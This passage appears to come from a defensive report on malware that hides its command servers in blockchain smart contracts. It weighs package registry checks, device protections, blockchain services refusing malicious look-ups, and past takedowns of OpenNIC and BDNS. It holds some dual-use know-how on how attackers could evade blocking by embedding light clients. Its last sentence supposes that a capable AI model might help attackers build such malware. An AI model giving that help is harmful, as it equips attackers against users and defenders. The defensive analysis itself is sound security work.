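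Package registries are a good place to stop one route of infection. UNC5342 and the ChainDrop attackers both spread malware through npm. A registry could hold each new version for automatic checks before developers can install it, though this would also delay fixes for dangerous flaws. These checks would not have protected the Japanese hotels or visitors to hacked WordPress sites.

Protection on devices covers more kinds of attack. Kojusner and colleagues recommend that companies block downloads of program files and update browsers automatically, so that employees know any request to update by hand is fake. These measures would stop the usual fake-update attack on managed computers, but not on home computers. Raghuprasad recommends watching for unusual blockchain queries and examining the memory of infected machines. Defenders can also check which program is making a query, because wallets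 and browsers read blockchains legitimately but many other programs have no reason to. Suspicious queries are hardest to identify on the computers of cryptocurrency developers, who may query blockchains all day and are among UNC5342's main targets.

Blockchain access services offer the most precise option because they can refuse look-ups of one malicious contract and still answer every other request. The attacker can create another contract, but already infected machines may know only the old address. Randall and colleagues describe the same problem for attackers whose malware can't find a new server, which leaves infected machines useless because nobody can update them.

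The main difficulty is getting enough services to cooperate. UNC5342's malware queried several at once, and Kojusner and colleagues found that a free access key with strict usage limits was enough for it. Services could require users to register before getting a key, but this would inconvenience honest developers somewhat, and attackers could register under false names. The services would also need a reliable list of malicious contracts and a way for contract owners to appeal, since a mistaken entry could cut users off from a legitimate application.

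Earlier action against such services had mixed results. Randall and colleagues describe OpenNIC, a volunteer service that looked up names on the Namecoin blockchain. In 2019 its volunteers voted to stop supporting Namecoin names because security companies had begun to block OpenNIC's servers. In 2021, defenders shut down some addresses of another service, BDNS, but it kept working for a time through the others. Randall and colleagues conclude that defenders should find all of a service's addresses and shut them down together.

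Blocking a whole blockchain is sometimes reasonable. An early survey that Randall and colleagues cite found meaningful websites at only 28 of 120,000 Namecoin domains, so blocking Namecoin would have affected few legitimate users. Ethereum has many legitimate users, so blocking it would do much more damage.

If most services began to refuse malicious look-ups, attackers could equip their malware with a light client, a small program that connects directly to a blockchain's network without storing the whole chain. Randall and colleagues found that light clients need few enough resources to fit inside malware. Building one in would take more programming than writing a contract that stores a line of text, so a capable AI model might help attackers more with this than it has with the dead drops Chainalysis counted.
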